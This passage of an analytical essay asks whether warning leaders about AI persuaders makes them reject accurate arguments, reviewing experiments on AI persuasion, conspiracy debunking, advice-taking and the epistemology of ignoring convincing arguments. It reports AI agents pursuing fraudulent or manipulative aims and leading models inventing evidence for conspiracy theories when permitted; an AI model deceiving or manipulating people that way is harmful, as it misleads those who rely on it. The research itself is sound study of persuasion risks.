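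Overall, 59% of the control group and 48% of the tutorial group did what the agent wanted. After adjustment for people's backgrounds, the tutorial cut the odds of doing so by 42% (odds ratio 0.58). This effect was barely statistically significant by the usual test, and it was not significant in any single scenario.

| Agent | Gave way after the video | Gave way after the tutorial | Average payment after the video | Average payment after the tutorial |
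|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 76% | 69% | $47 | $50 |
| Fraud | 32% | 26% | $20 | $11 |
| Hotel | 60% | 45% | n/a | n/a |

The averages in the table include people who paid nothing.

If giving to the charity counts as accepting a warranted challenge and paying the fraudster counts as an unwarranted concession, the control group has a d′ (ability to tell the two apart) of 1.16 and a c (reluctance to accept either) of −0.12, while the tutorial group has a d′ of 1.14 and a c of 0.07. The tutorial group was slightly more reluctant to accept either request and no better at telling the charity from the fraud. But only 34 and 42 people in the two groups faced the fraudster, so the tutorial could have raised or lowered d′ by up to about 0.8. People may also have good reasons not to give to a good charity.

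The amounts of money are more favorable to the tutorial. Tutorial participants who gave to the charity gave more than donors in the control group, and those who paid the fraudster paid less than their control counterparts. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people responded differently to ethical and malicious requests. That may be right, but only 11 people in each group paid the fraudster, so a few large or small payments could produce the difference.

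Fan and colleagues also note that people who took the tutorial rated the hotel agent as more truthful, although fewer of them chose the hotel it was promoting. The rating came from a question about whether people felt they had enough information to decide, so it is poor evidence about honesty. People can also think well of an adviser and still ignore the advice. The researchers accept that the tutorial may build a "general resistance that does not distinguish between manipulative and legitimate persuasive intent".

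The tutorial improved people's scores on a questionnaire about AI, but neither those scores nor trust in AI explained why fewer of them were persuaded. Trust fell by about the same amount in the group that watched the history video, so that video may also have made people warier.

### When the AI is right

In all three studies, the AI argued a political case, pursued a harmful aim or asked for money. Conspiracy theories are a better test of how a warning affects good arguments, because most popular ones are false and someone who abandons one is usually accepting a correction. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. An AI turned each answer into a single statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 then argued against it with evidence that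 addressed the participant's reasons, and the participant rated the statement again.

The 1,290 participants in the first study each had one of eight versions of this conversation. In the basic version, belief fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. In the overt version, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. Presenting the exchange as a debate made no clear difference either. Belief fell much less in only one version, by 3.8 points. In that version, the researchers instructed the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, and it told stories, drew analogies and appealed to sympathy for the victims of events such as 9/11.

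This is the most encouraging result here for anyone who wants to warn leaders without making them less open to good arguments, but it is imprecise because only 132 people had the overt version. The 95% credible interval for the difference from the basic version runs from 6.1 points worse to 2.5 points better. Costello and colleagues put the probability that the overt version kept at least half the basic effect at 97% or more, so such a warning probably does not halve the effect of a good argument, though it could easily remove a quarter of it. The study had an 80% chance of detecting only differences larger than about half the basic effect, so it might well have missed a cut as large as the 48% in the political experiments.

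People who trust AI less are also somewhat less persuaded by its accurate arguments. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with 2.1 more points of correction. People well below average in trust still moved 10.7 points more than similar people who had chatted with the AI about something else. If the link is causal, a warning that lowered trust by half a point would make an accurate AI about one point less persuasive.

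### Do forewarned people still yield to evidence?

The warning worked against political advocacy but seemed to do little against well-documented corrections. Taking the facts away from the AI made its corrections less persuasive, while announcing its purpose did not. These results might suggest that people who expect persuasion resist rhetoric but still yield to evidence. If so, warning leaders about AI persuaders would do little to weaken the arguments they need to hear.

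Orchinik and Rand's results give reason to doubt that warnings make people resist only rhetoric. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned GPT-4.1 to argue with facts or with emotional appeals. If warned people resisted only rhetoric, the warning should have worked mainly against the emotional appeals. They found no sign that the warning's effect varied across their 32 separate estimates, two of which came from the factual and emotional versions. This was a general test for variation, so it could have missed a moderate difference between those two versions.

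Costello and colleagues also never told participants that the AI arguing without facts was trying to persuade them. To show that a warning reduces the effect of rhetoric but not of evidence, they would have needed a group that was told this and moved by less than 3.8 points.

The warnings differed. Costello and colleagues told people what the AI would try to do, while Orchinik and Rand told them that its answers might be inaccurate and selective. People who expect the AI to argue against them still have reason to look at its evidence, but those who expect it to select its evidence have some reason to discount even true facts. This difference could explain the whole pattern of results, even if evidence has no special power to persuade people who are on guard.

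The subject matter could also explain the difference in results. One of the AI's claims about the Moon landings was that a horizontal rod held out the top edge of the Apollo flag. A single fact like that can refute a reason for believing in a hoax, but no single fact settles how much housing a neighbourhood should have. The experiments also used different models and participants.

If people still yield to evidence after a warning, they may be yielding to anything that looks like evidence. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the AI's effect was more closely related to how many factual claims it made than to how many of them were accurate, and participants barely noticed which persuaders made false claims. A warned leader might therefore resist an emotional appeal and still accept an invented statistic.

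Telling a leader that an AI is trying to change her mind probably does little to stop her from accepting an accurate argument that rests on specific facts she can look up. If the AI points out that two entries in a safety log contradict each other, for example, she can open the log and check. The warning is more likely to block an accurate argument when it casts doubt on the AI's accuracy, or when the argument depends on a judgement, such as whether the risk of delaying a security fix outweighs the value of further tests.

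### Intellectual humility

Perhaps a habit of mind can protect people from AI misinformation without a warning. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, studied intellectual humility, the recognition that one's knowledge is limited and one's views may be wrong. They asked 99 students at a Polish university how much they agreed with statements such as "My views on health may turn out to be incorrect". Each student read one conversation in which an AI gave advice about exercise and mental health. GPT-4 wrote all the conversations in the same format and length. One was scientifically accurate, one made dubious claims such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one relied on invented concepts, including the idea that contracting muscles produce electromagnetic fields that realign neural pathways.

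Humbler students found the pseudoscience less credible. Humility's correlation with perceived credibility was −0.39 for the dubious conversation and −0.46 for the invented one. It was −0.04 for the accurate conversation, so humility did not seem to make students doubt good advice. Any protection for leaders should ideally show the same pattern, which runs against the worry that people who doubt their own views will believe anything.

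The study is small, with 33 students for each conversation. The correlation for accurate advice could plausibly be anywhere from −0.38 to 0.31, and it did not differ significantly from the correlation for the invented concepts in a direct comparison. An analysis that pooled the two pseudoscientific conversations found a clear difference, but Rządeczka and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive". Each kind of advice also appeared in only one conversation, so quirks of the text may have affected the results. Students who know more biology may be both humbler and better at spotting nonsense, in which case a course in humility would not help anyone else. The study also did not require anyone to give up a view of their own.

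Costello and colleagues found something similar in data from an earlier experiment, in which people talked to an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking lost more of that belief, with each standard deviation adding 3.7 points to the drop. They took the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so some may have described themselves as more open because they had changed their minds.

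The Polish students also rated the advice as equally credible whether they thought an AI or a person had written it. A label that only identifies an adviser as an AI may therefore have little effect either way, and the effect of the political warnings probably came from what they also said about persuasion and bias.

### The experiment that would decide it

Each of these five studies answers part of the question, but none tests a warning with both an accurate and a misleading AI. Orchinik and Rand say that future work should address how to preserve the benefits of accurate AI. A suitable experiment would use questions with definite answers, like the puzzles Jones and colleagues gave their participants. Some participants would start with a wrong answer and talk to an AI that argued for the right one with accurate evidence. Others would start with the right answer and talk to an AI that argued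 for a wrong one with false or selective evidence. Half of each group would read the warning first. The researchers would then compare how much the warning reduced acceptance of right answers with how much it reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

The two AIs would have to be about equally persuasive without a warning. Otherwise, a warning might seem to reduce the accurate AI's influence less simply because its case was stronger. Participants would also have to be unable to tell from the style or topic which AI they had. To test whether evidence still changes people's minds, the researchers could add versions of both AIs that argue without facts. To test the wording of the warning, they could compare a plain statement of the AI's purpose with one that also questions its accuracy.

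A warning that makes a leader less receptive to accurate AI arguments as well as inaccurate ones can do more harm than good. Suppose a leader hears 100 challenges a year, all from an AI. Twenty are warranted, and she accepts 80% of those and 40% of the others. If a warning halves her acceptance of both kinds, she misses 12 warranted corrections instead of 4 and makes 16 unwarranted concessions instead of 32. If both errors are equally bad, the warning helps, because her total falls from 36 to 28. If a missed correction is ten times as bad, the warning hurts, because her weighted total rises from 72 to 136. A warning that halved only her acceptance of unwarranted challenges would lower the weighted total from 72 to 56. The existing experiments don't show which kind of warning she has.

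Suppose each AI moves belief by 11 points without a warning, and changes in belief vary about as much as they did in Costello and colleagues' basic conversation. Distinguishing a warning that halves only the misleading AI's effect from one that halves both would then take about 450 people in each of the four groups, or 1,800 in all. To also detect a warning that cuts the accurate AI's effect by a quarter, the two groups that talk to that AI would need about 900 people each. That would bring the total to about 2,700, fewer than Orchinik and Rand had.

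## When it is rational to ignore a convincing argument

A warning about AI persuaders does harm when it makes a leader reject an accurate argument. But some writers hold that people should often reject arguments they find convincing, because being convinced is poor evidence that the other person is right. On that view, a leader loses little by rejecting a good argument, since she could not have told it from a bad one.

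### Epistemic learned helplessness

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that it can be rational to ignore a convincing argument. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a new chronology for the ancient world, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other crackpots, several of whom seemed to have proved theories that contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history, and he now accepts what professors of archaeology believe. If someone shows him a good argument for a different chronology, he will agree that it makes complete sense but won't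 change his mind.

Psychologists use "learned helplessness" for the way animals and people stop trying after repeated failures. Alexander thinks it is similarly sensible for most people to give up on judging arguments about most subjects, because otherwise any smooth talker could convince them of anything. He compares them to doctors who ignore exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, and wait for expert bodies to review the evidence. He still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, and gives up only on subjects he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments.

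### When being convinced is no evidence

Alexander justifies the policy with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when evidence arrives. For a leader who has just heard a convincing argument against one of her policies, the rule is

odds that the policy is wrong, afterwards = odds that it is wrong, beforehand × L

L = P(convincing argument, if the policy is wrong) ÷ P(convincing argument, if the policy is right)

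If a leader would hear a convincing argument just as often whether her policy was right or wrong, the likelihood ratio L is 1 and the argument should not change her confidence in the policy. In signal detection terms, her discrimination (d′) is then zero.

The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that false arguments turn up as often as true ones, as well as sounding as good. If people seldom build a convincing case against a sound policy, hearing one is still evidence that the policy is unsound. L is also rarely exactly 1. If it is 1.2, a single argument should raise her estimate of the chance that she is wrong from 10% to only about 12%, so she loses little by ignoring it. Ten independent arguments of that strength should raise it to 41%, but if she ignored each one as it came, she would stay at 10%.

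Commenters in *Epistemic learned helplessness*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, disagree about how widely the policy should apply. One objects that Alexander has only restated his ignorance of a subject, and that a person can learn to judge arguments better. Another replies that most people, in most fields, should not trust themselves to do so. A third argues in the policy's favour that people known to be persuadable attract bad actors. A leader who gives way easily will therefore find a larger share of manipulators among the people who ask to see her.

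A policy of ignoring convincing arguments also needs something reliable to fall back on. Alexander defers to archaeologists who have spent their careers on the evidence. A leader who ignores an argument about her own testing policy usually keeps the view she already held, which she may have got from the last convincing person she heard.

The habit of ignoring convincing arguments also blocks true conclusions, as Alexander accepts. He is glad that some people never acquire it, since he thinks only they can discover that something basic is wrong and persuade others to consider it. A society can leave that work to a few eccentrics. But if the head of an AI company refuses to consider that her tests are faulty, an eccentric who sees the fault may have no way to stop the release.

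### An adviser who may be a manipulator

A leader usually doubts her advisers' honesty as well as her own judgement. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that her policy is wrong. An honest adviser who investigates will produce a convincing argument against it 80% of the time if it is wrong and 20% of the time if it is right. A skilled manipulator will produce one 95% of the time either way.

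If she is sure the adviser is honest, L is 80 ÷ 20, or 4. Her odds that the policy is wrong rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. If she thinks he is equally likely to be honest or a manipulator, she should expect a convincing argument 87.5% of the time if the policy is wrong (the average of 80 and 95) and 57.5% of the time if it is right (the average of 20 and 95). L is then about 1.5, and her probability rises to only 14%.

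The table extends the calculation to more arguments, assuming that each one succeeds or fails independently, given whether the policy is wrong and whether the adviser is honest. The last column gives her belief if each argument comes from a different adviser, each with an independent 50% chance of being a manipulator.

| Convincing arguments heard | Policy is wrong (adviser surely honest) | Policy is wrong (one adviser, 50% likely to be a manipulator) | That adviser is a manipulator | Policy is wrong (a new doubtful adviser each time) |
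|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 14% | 79% | 14% |
| 2 | 64% | 15% | 90% | 20% |
| 5 | 99% | 14% | 96% | 48% |
| 10 | over 99% | 12% | 98% | 88% |

An honest adviser who is right can't persuade the leader just by making more arguments. After his second convincing argument, each further one makes her slightly less inclined to think that her policy is wrong. An honest adviser with a good case fails to convince her 20% of the time, so an unbroken run of successes looks more like the work of a manipulator. Even if honest advisers with a good case were as convincing as manipulators, one adviser whose honesty she doubted could at most double the odds she gives to her policy being wrong, which would raise the probability from 10% to 18%.

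She is 90% sure that the policy is right, and honest advisers seldom find convincing arguments against a right policy, so a convincing argument from him makes her doubt his honesty. Her doubt grows with her confidence in the policy. After one argument, she puts the probability that he is a manipulator at 79%, while a leader who began 50% sure of the policy would put it at 66%.

The damage carries over to other subjects. Suppose the adviser, whom she now thinks 90% likely to be a manipulator, makes a convincing case against another policy that she also thinks 10% likely to be wrong. Her probability that this policy is wrong rises only to 10.6%, so he has lost almost all his influence. If another adviser looks into the first policy and finds nothing convincing to say against it, her probability that this adviser is honest rises from 50% to 94%. If she promotes the people she trusts, she will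 gather advisers who have never given her a good reason to change course.

Her calculations are correct, but the result depends on her starting estimate that half of such advisers are manipulators. If the true share is 5%, two convincing arguments should take her to 47%, but she stops at 15%. His arguments will not correct this estimate, because she counts each one as further evidence against him. To correct it, she would need to find out later whether he had been right, or hear from people whose honesty does not depend on his. Five doubtful advisers who independently reach the same conclusion move her to 48%. If the same person is behind them all, they count for no more than one.

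### Can AI argue as well for falsehood as for truth?

In this example, the manipulator is equally convincing whichever side is right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI systems can be as convincing when arguing for falsehoods as for the truth. Their 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and in most versions it was allowed to lie. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing against them nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

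The first study, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. In both studies, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. Anyone who judged what was true by how strong the arguments felt would therefore have done slightly worse than someone who ignored that feeling.

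On average, this strongly supports Alexander's premise, but the people who changed their minds most are an exception. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory and 7% of those who heard the case for one. If the same held for a leader, an argument that changed her mind that much would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, enough to raise the probability that its conclusion is true from 10% to 20%. The researchers found the pattern only after looking at the data, though it recurred in their last study. The pattern may also depend more on the subject being conspiracy theories than on which side is true, since a person can drop a suspicion entirely after learning one fact but seldom becomes certain of a plot in one conversation.

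The third study used ordinary GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate arguments. The case against the theories stayed about as effective, at 11.0 points, while the case for them fell to 4.6, partly because the AI declined to argue for the theory in about 15% of those conversations and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it still had about two-thirds of its usual effect, because it could pick true facts and leave out their context. A memo may therefore mislead a leader even if every claim in it checks out.

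AI systems also differ in what they will do for a manipulator. Costello and colleagues gave four leading models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. A leader therefore learns more about an argument's worth from which system produced it, and under what instructions, than from how strong it feels.

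Participants who trusted AI more moved further in both directions. Distrust would therefore have protected people from the false arguments but also made them less responsive to the true ones, as one would expect of hardening that only raises the threshold for changing one's mind. People were more selective about acting on their new beliefs. In the last study, after hearing the case against a theory, the share willing to post publicly in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, the share rose by no more than about 9 points with any model. The posts were only mock-ups, but people may apply a stricter test before acting in public than before agreeing in a chat.

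The false beliefs were also easy to correct right away. In the first study, belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level, after the researchers told people that the AI had misled them and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. A leader who can hear from the other side before she acts therefore risks less by listening to a persuader. This protection fails if the persuader has already convinced her not to listen to the other side.

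*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines persuasiveness and accuracy in 19 AI models that argued about British politics with 76,977 people. Telling the models to use plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive instruction, but it made the strongest models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction and 78% with others. The paper estimates that an AI set up for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version tested. It also estimates that about 30% of that AI's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average version.

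False claims did not seem to make the arguments more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. That increase was too small for a strong test, but they also found no sign across all their conditions that inaccurate claims persuaded better, once they accounted for the total number of claims. An AI trained to persuade probably makes more claims than it can get right. If so, a leader should treat a large amount of evidence from such a system with some caution, because the training that leads it to make more claims also leads it to make more errors.

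### Knowing that the other side is wrong

In a 1972 lecture, Saul Kripke raised the puzzle of whether a person who already knows the truth needs to consider arguments against it. Gilbert Harman gave the puzzle its usual form in 1973, and *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* reprints his version. If I know that something is true, I know that any evidence against it is evidence against a truth, and therefore misleading. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. It seems to follow that once I know something, I may disregard all future evidence against it. Philosophers call this the dogmatism paradox because each step looks right but the conclusion looks terrible.

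Harman replies that people can lose knowledge. Suppose the chief executive knows on Monday that the outside team's tests differ from the earlier ones. On Tuesday, an engineer shows her two sets of test files that match line for line. If the files are good enough evidence, she no longer knows that the tests differ. She then no longer knows that the files are misleading, so she can't ignore them for that reason.

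A shrewd dogmatist could respond by deciding on Monday never to look at any files. Harman's reply doesn't obviously rule that out, because on Monday she does have the knowledge. But she can foresee that by leaving a file unopened she might miss evidence that she is wrong. Her claim to know is also weaker than it feels, because few beliefs about a policy count as knowledge. Someone who is 90% sure that her policy is right should already accept a 10% chance that it is wrong, before she hears any argument against it.

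Jeremy Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* offers a more careful defence of closed-mindedness. Fantl argues that a person can know an argument is misleading even when each step seems compelling and she can't find the flaw. *The Upshot of the Book*, a summary of the case, adds that if an argument is misleading, that is a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion, just as knowing that a glass contains petrol is a decisive reason not to drink from it.

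The first claim is surely true of some beliefs. Alexander says that he has never heard a coherent refutation of the argument that we probably live in a computer simulation, and has never met anyone who lives as though it were sound. People are right to be surer of some things than of their ability to find mistakes in an argument. But a leader who wrongly thinks she knows something will apply Fantl's rule as confidently as one who does know. The rule suits beliefs backed by a lot of independent evidence, such as that a stranger's scheme for guaranteed profits will lose her money. A belief that one set of tests repeats another is different, because it may rest on a single briefing.

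Fantl also argues that listening to someone with no intention of being moved can be manipulative. A leader who invites objections to a decision she has already made in private wastes her staff's effort and gives them false hope. If she knows she is right, it is more honest to tell them the matter is settled.

### Discrediting the other side in advance

A leader's idea of which arguments are misleading may come from someone else. Endre Begby, in *Evidential Preemption*, discusses speakers who make a claim and warn that others will deny it. A chief of staff might tell the chief executive, "The safety team will say the test was faulty, but it was fine." He gives no reason to think the team is wrong, but when the team comes to see her, she may feel she has already heard its case and allowed for it.

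Begby argues that this can be a rational response. If she has good reason to trust the chief of staff about the test, she also has good reason to trust his view of the evidence about it, including the evidence he expects the team to present. Because she already expects the objection, it should not move her much when it comes. Begby calls the exploitative use of this technique "epistemic grooming", though he thinks honest speakers can also use it to guide people who can't assess all the evidence themselves. In a book chapter with the same title, *Evidential Preemption*, he uses the phrase "epistemic inoculation". The technique closely resembles psychological inoculation, except that the speaker leaves out the refutation.

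Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, argues that warning someone about opposing views does not itself make it rational to ignore them. He imagines asking a stranger for the time. She answers that it is two o'clock and warns him that others may say four, which should make us trust her less. He then imagines someone asking a professor of constitutional law about a Supreme Court decision. The professor's answer may justify ignoring television pundits who disagree, even without a warning, because the professor knows more than they do. It would not justify ignoring an equally eminent scholar.

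Butzer seems right about most cases, as the likelihood ratio shows. Suppose the safety team objects 80% of the time when a test is faulty and 20% of the time when it is fine. If the chief of staff has merely seen the team's memo, he has told the chief executive that the team objects, and she should raise her estimate that the test was faulty as soon as he speaks. The objection is still evidence even though she expected the memo. It would be worthless only if the team objected just as often to good tests, and the chief of staff has given her no reason to believe that.

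If the chief of staff had said that the team raised the same objection to each of the last ten releases, and that it proved unfounded every time, he would have given her such a reason. She could also look up the record. A warning about an adviser is more useful when she can check it, because the person giving it may be the manipulator.

### When free evidence is worth refusing

A theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 counts against all these reasons for not listening. It shows that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had made a similar argument in 1931. Someone who receives evidence can always do what she would have done without it, so the evidence can't lower her expected result, and it raises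 that result if it would sometimes lead her to a better choice.

Suppose the leader with a 10% chance of being wrong loses 5 if she keeps a wrong policy and 1 if she abandons a right one. If she listens to nobody, she keeps the policy, and her expected loss is 0.5 (10% of 5). If she asks an adviser who is certainly honest and gives way when he convinces her, she abandons a right policy 18% of the time and keeps a wrong one 2% of the time, so her expected loss is 0.28 (18% of 1 plus 2% of 5).

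With the adviser who is as likely to be a manipulator as not, she should change the policy only if her probability of being wrong exceeds one in six, or about 17%. His arguments never raise it above 15.4%, so she keeps the policy whatever he says. Her expected loss is still 0.5, the same as if she had not listened.

Now suppose she correctly expects that she will forget her doubts and give way if he convinces her. She then abandons a right policy about 52% of the time, and her expected cost is 0.58, so she would do better not to meet him. Skyrms points out that Good's theorem assumes a decision-maker who is certain that she will revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act in light of them. In his counterexample, a prisoner of the *Star Trek* villain Khan expects a worm in his brain to make him draw the opposite of the correct conclusion from any experiment. Schwarz's *Counterexamples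 to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as usually stated.

The philosopher David Christensen made a related point with an imaginary drug that leaves people convinced they can fly. Normally, knowing that I will be sure of something tomorrow gives me good reason to believe it today. If I know that the drug will make me sure, I have no reason to believe it today, and I have good reason to guard against acting on it tomorrow. Similarly, a leader who has noticed that she always agrees with a certain negotiator by the end of dinner can decline the dinner or refuse to sign anything until the next day.

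This is the best argument for hardening in this philosophical literature, but it is easy to abuse. A leader who treats any change in her views as corruption will never accept a correction, because every correction requires her to believe something she now rejects. She needs a sign of corruption that doesn't depend on the conclusion, such as fatigue or a record of regretting agreements she made under the same conditions. An adviser's opposition to her policy doesn't qualify, because it is itself a conclusion.

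Good's theorem also applies only when gathering the evidence has no downside. A meeting takes up a leader's time, and it may attract more lobbyists if they see that she can be reached. These are reasons to see fewer people, but not to discount what she learns from those she does see.

### Listening to several people at once

So far, the leader has mostly faced one persuader. A mathematical model published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024 looks at what happens when someone adopts the majority view among several people, counting her own opinion as one vote. The people she accepts as advisers are a mixture. Reliable ones support the right answer more often than not, and unreliable ones support the wrong answer more often than not. Each adviser is then right with probability

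p = s × r + (1 − s) × (1 − u)

where s is the chance that an adviser she accepts is reliable, r is how often reliable people are right, and u is how often unreliable people are wrong. If s and r are both 60% and u is 70%, p is 48%. Listening then makes her less accurate, and listening to more people makes her less accurate still, even though she picks her advisers better than chance. Once p is above 50%, consulting enough people will eventually make her almost certain to be right.

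A leader may need more advisers than anyone can manage. Suppose r and u are both 80%, s is 70%, and the leader consults four advisers, about as many opinions as people can keep in mind besides their own. Each adviser is right 62% of the time, and the majority of the five is right about 78% of the time, compared with 80% for the leader alone. In the model, consulting two or four people helps at any level of competence only if at least 85% of those she accepts are reliable.

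She does much better if she also judges what people say. Suppose she keeps a good argument 70% of the time and rejects a bad one 70% of the time. The arguments she keeps are then right 79% of the time instead of 62%, and if she follows the majority among her own view and four such arguments, she is right about 94% of the time. In some situations in the model, being able to judge content barely better than guessing determines whether listening helps.

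This is a better reason to listen than a general admiration for open minds, but it depends on simplifications. The model counts the leader's own opinion as one vote in five, which a leader would seldom do. It also assumes that every adviser is independent, which a manipulator will try to prevent. If one person uses an AI system to write all four opinions under different names, they always agree and outvote her. She is then right only 62% of the time if she doesn't judge their content. Filtering the arguments as before raises this to 79%, slightly below her accuracy alone.

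## What habitual suspicion of advisers does to leaders

In the voting model, the leader gave each adviser's opinion as much weight as her own. Most people give others' opinions less weight than their own, and people who feel powerful seem to give them even less. A leader who takes training in being suspicious of advisers has therefore probably been listening to them too little already.

### How much weight powerful people give to advice

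Psychologists measure openness to advice by asking people to estimate something, showing them someone else's estimate and letting them revise their own. They then calculate

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

If a chief executive expects a round of safety tests to take 10 weeks, hears 20 from her head of testing and settles on 12, she has given the advice a weight of 0.2, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it outright. If the two are equally well informed and make independent errors, the best weight is 0.5, a simple average. A weight of 0.2 would be right if the adviser's typical error were twice as large as the chief executive's.

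In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) asked 254 adults to guess the value of the coins in three jars. Some participants then wrote about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and the rest about their recent meals. Everyone then saw guesses that supposedly came from another student and could revise their own. People who had recalled having power gave this advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had recalled lacking it and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. The advice was actually the right answer, to the nearest dollar, so the people who felt powerful corrected less of their error. They were also more confident in their first guesses, which were no more accurate than anyone else's.

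An experiment in which the advice is always right can't test whether doubting advice ever helps. In another experiment, 126 students estimated tuition fees at seven universities and saw real guesses from earlier students, some of them poor. Students who had recalled having power gave this advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for those who had recalled lacking it. The powerful group's final answers were off by $10,015 on average and the other group's by $8,748, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

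The effect is harder to see at work. See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people, most of them still in full-time jobs, who were about to start a business degree. Each rated their own power in their organisation, and about four colleagues rated how readily they reconsidered decisions. The correlation between power and willingness to reconsider was only −0.09, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The link became statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the person's sex, how long the colleagues had worked with them and whether the colleagues thought them a good leader. Colleagues also tended to rate people who took advice as better leaders (a correlation of 0.57). That should reassure leaders who fear that taking advice looks weak, though colleagues may rate someone they like highly on everything.

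Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, report much larger effects. When 132 students guessed the value of coins in jars, those who had recalled having power gave advice a weight of 0.14, and those who had recalled lacking it gave it 0.63. In another experiment, 199 students guessed people's weight from photographs, with advice from either an average performer in an earlier session or someone in its top 5%. Students who had recalled lacking power ignored the average performer 31% of the time and the top performer 7%. Those who had recalled having power ignored them 53% and 56% of the time, respectively.

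If using the top performer's advice counts as a hit and using the average performer's as a false alarm, students who felt powerless had a d′ of about 1.0 and students who felt powerful had a d′ of about zero. On these figures, power makes people unable to tell a good adviser from an ordinary one, as well as reluctant to listen to either. Tost and colleagues attribute this partly to rivalry, because students who felt powerful reported feeling more competitive when their adviser was an expert.

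These numbers call for caution. Harvard University investigators concluded that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a project that asked her collaborators where the data in their joint papers came from, attributes all four of this paper's experiments to Gino, though it publishes collaborators' answers without vetting them. This is not evidence that the data are false. But the gap between the two groups in the coin experiment is more than five times the gap that See and colleagues found with almost the same task, and the smaller estimate is safer to use.

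### Chief executives and their own forecasts

Leaders can also be corrected without an adviser, as when a company misses its earnings forecast and everyone can see by how much. Chen, Crossland and Luo (2015), in *Making the same mistake all over again*, examined how chief executives respond to such errors. Chen's summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Can Your Firm Afford an Overconfident CEO?*, covers forecasts by more than 300 chief executives over 15 years. The researchers judged overconfidence by how the press portrayed the executives, whether they had kept stock options that were already worth cashing in, and how successful their firms had recently been. The more overconfident the executives were, the less notice they took of past errors and the less their forecasts improved. The difference was larger for forecasts made long before the year-end, when executives can blame a miss on more outside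 events.

Part of the difference may come from who kept forecasting. Executives with little overconfidence were more likely to stop issuing forecasts after a bad miss, and those who stopped may have been the ones who would have kept missing. This is still the evidence closest to the question, because it comes from real leaders whose forecasts can later be checked against company accounts.

Schumacher, Keck and Tang (2020) reach a compatible result in *Biased interpretation of performance feedback*, using a formal model in which overconfident chief executives are less willing to take new risks after poor results. However, an overconfident executive can help or hinder a failing firm, depending on whether the executive led it into trouble or arrived during the decline, according to University of Mannheim Business School's *CEO Overconfidence in Turnarounds*.

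### Politicians and unwelcome numbers

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave 954 Danish city councillors tables of invented figures on two suppliers of a public service and asked which had performed better. The question took some arithmetic but had only one right answer. Some councillors saw the suppliers labelled "supplier A" and "supplier B", and others saw them labelled as public and private. Outsourcing is a long-running dispute in Danish local politics, and councillors who saw the public and private labels tended to misread figures that went against their views.

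The researchers expected more evidence to overcome the influence of councillors' prior views. In another experiment, they varied the amount of information while keeping the suppliers' relative performance the same. The more evidence councillors received, the more their prior views influenced their answers. A survey of 1,006 ordinary Danes showed much the same patterns. A longer memo may give readers who already hold a firm view more material to support it.

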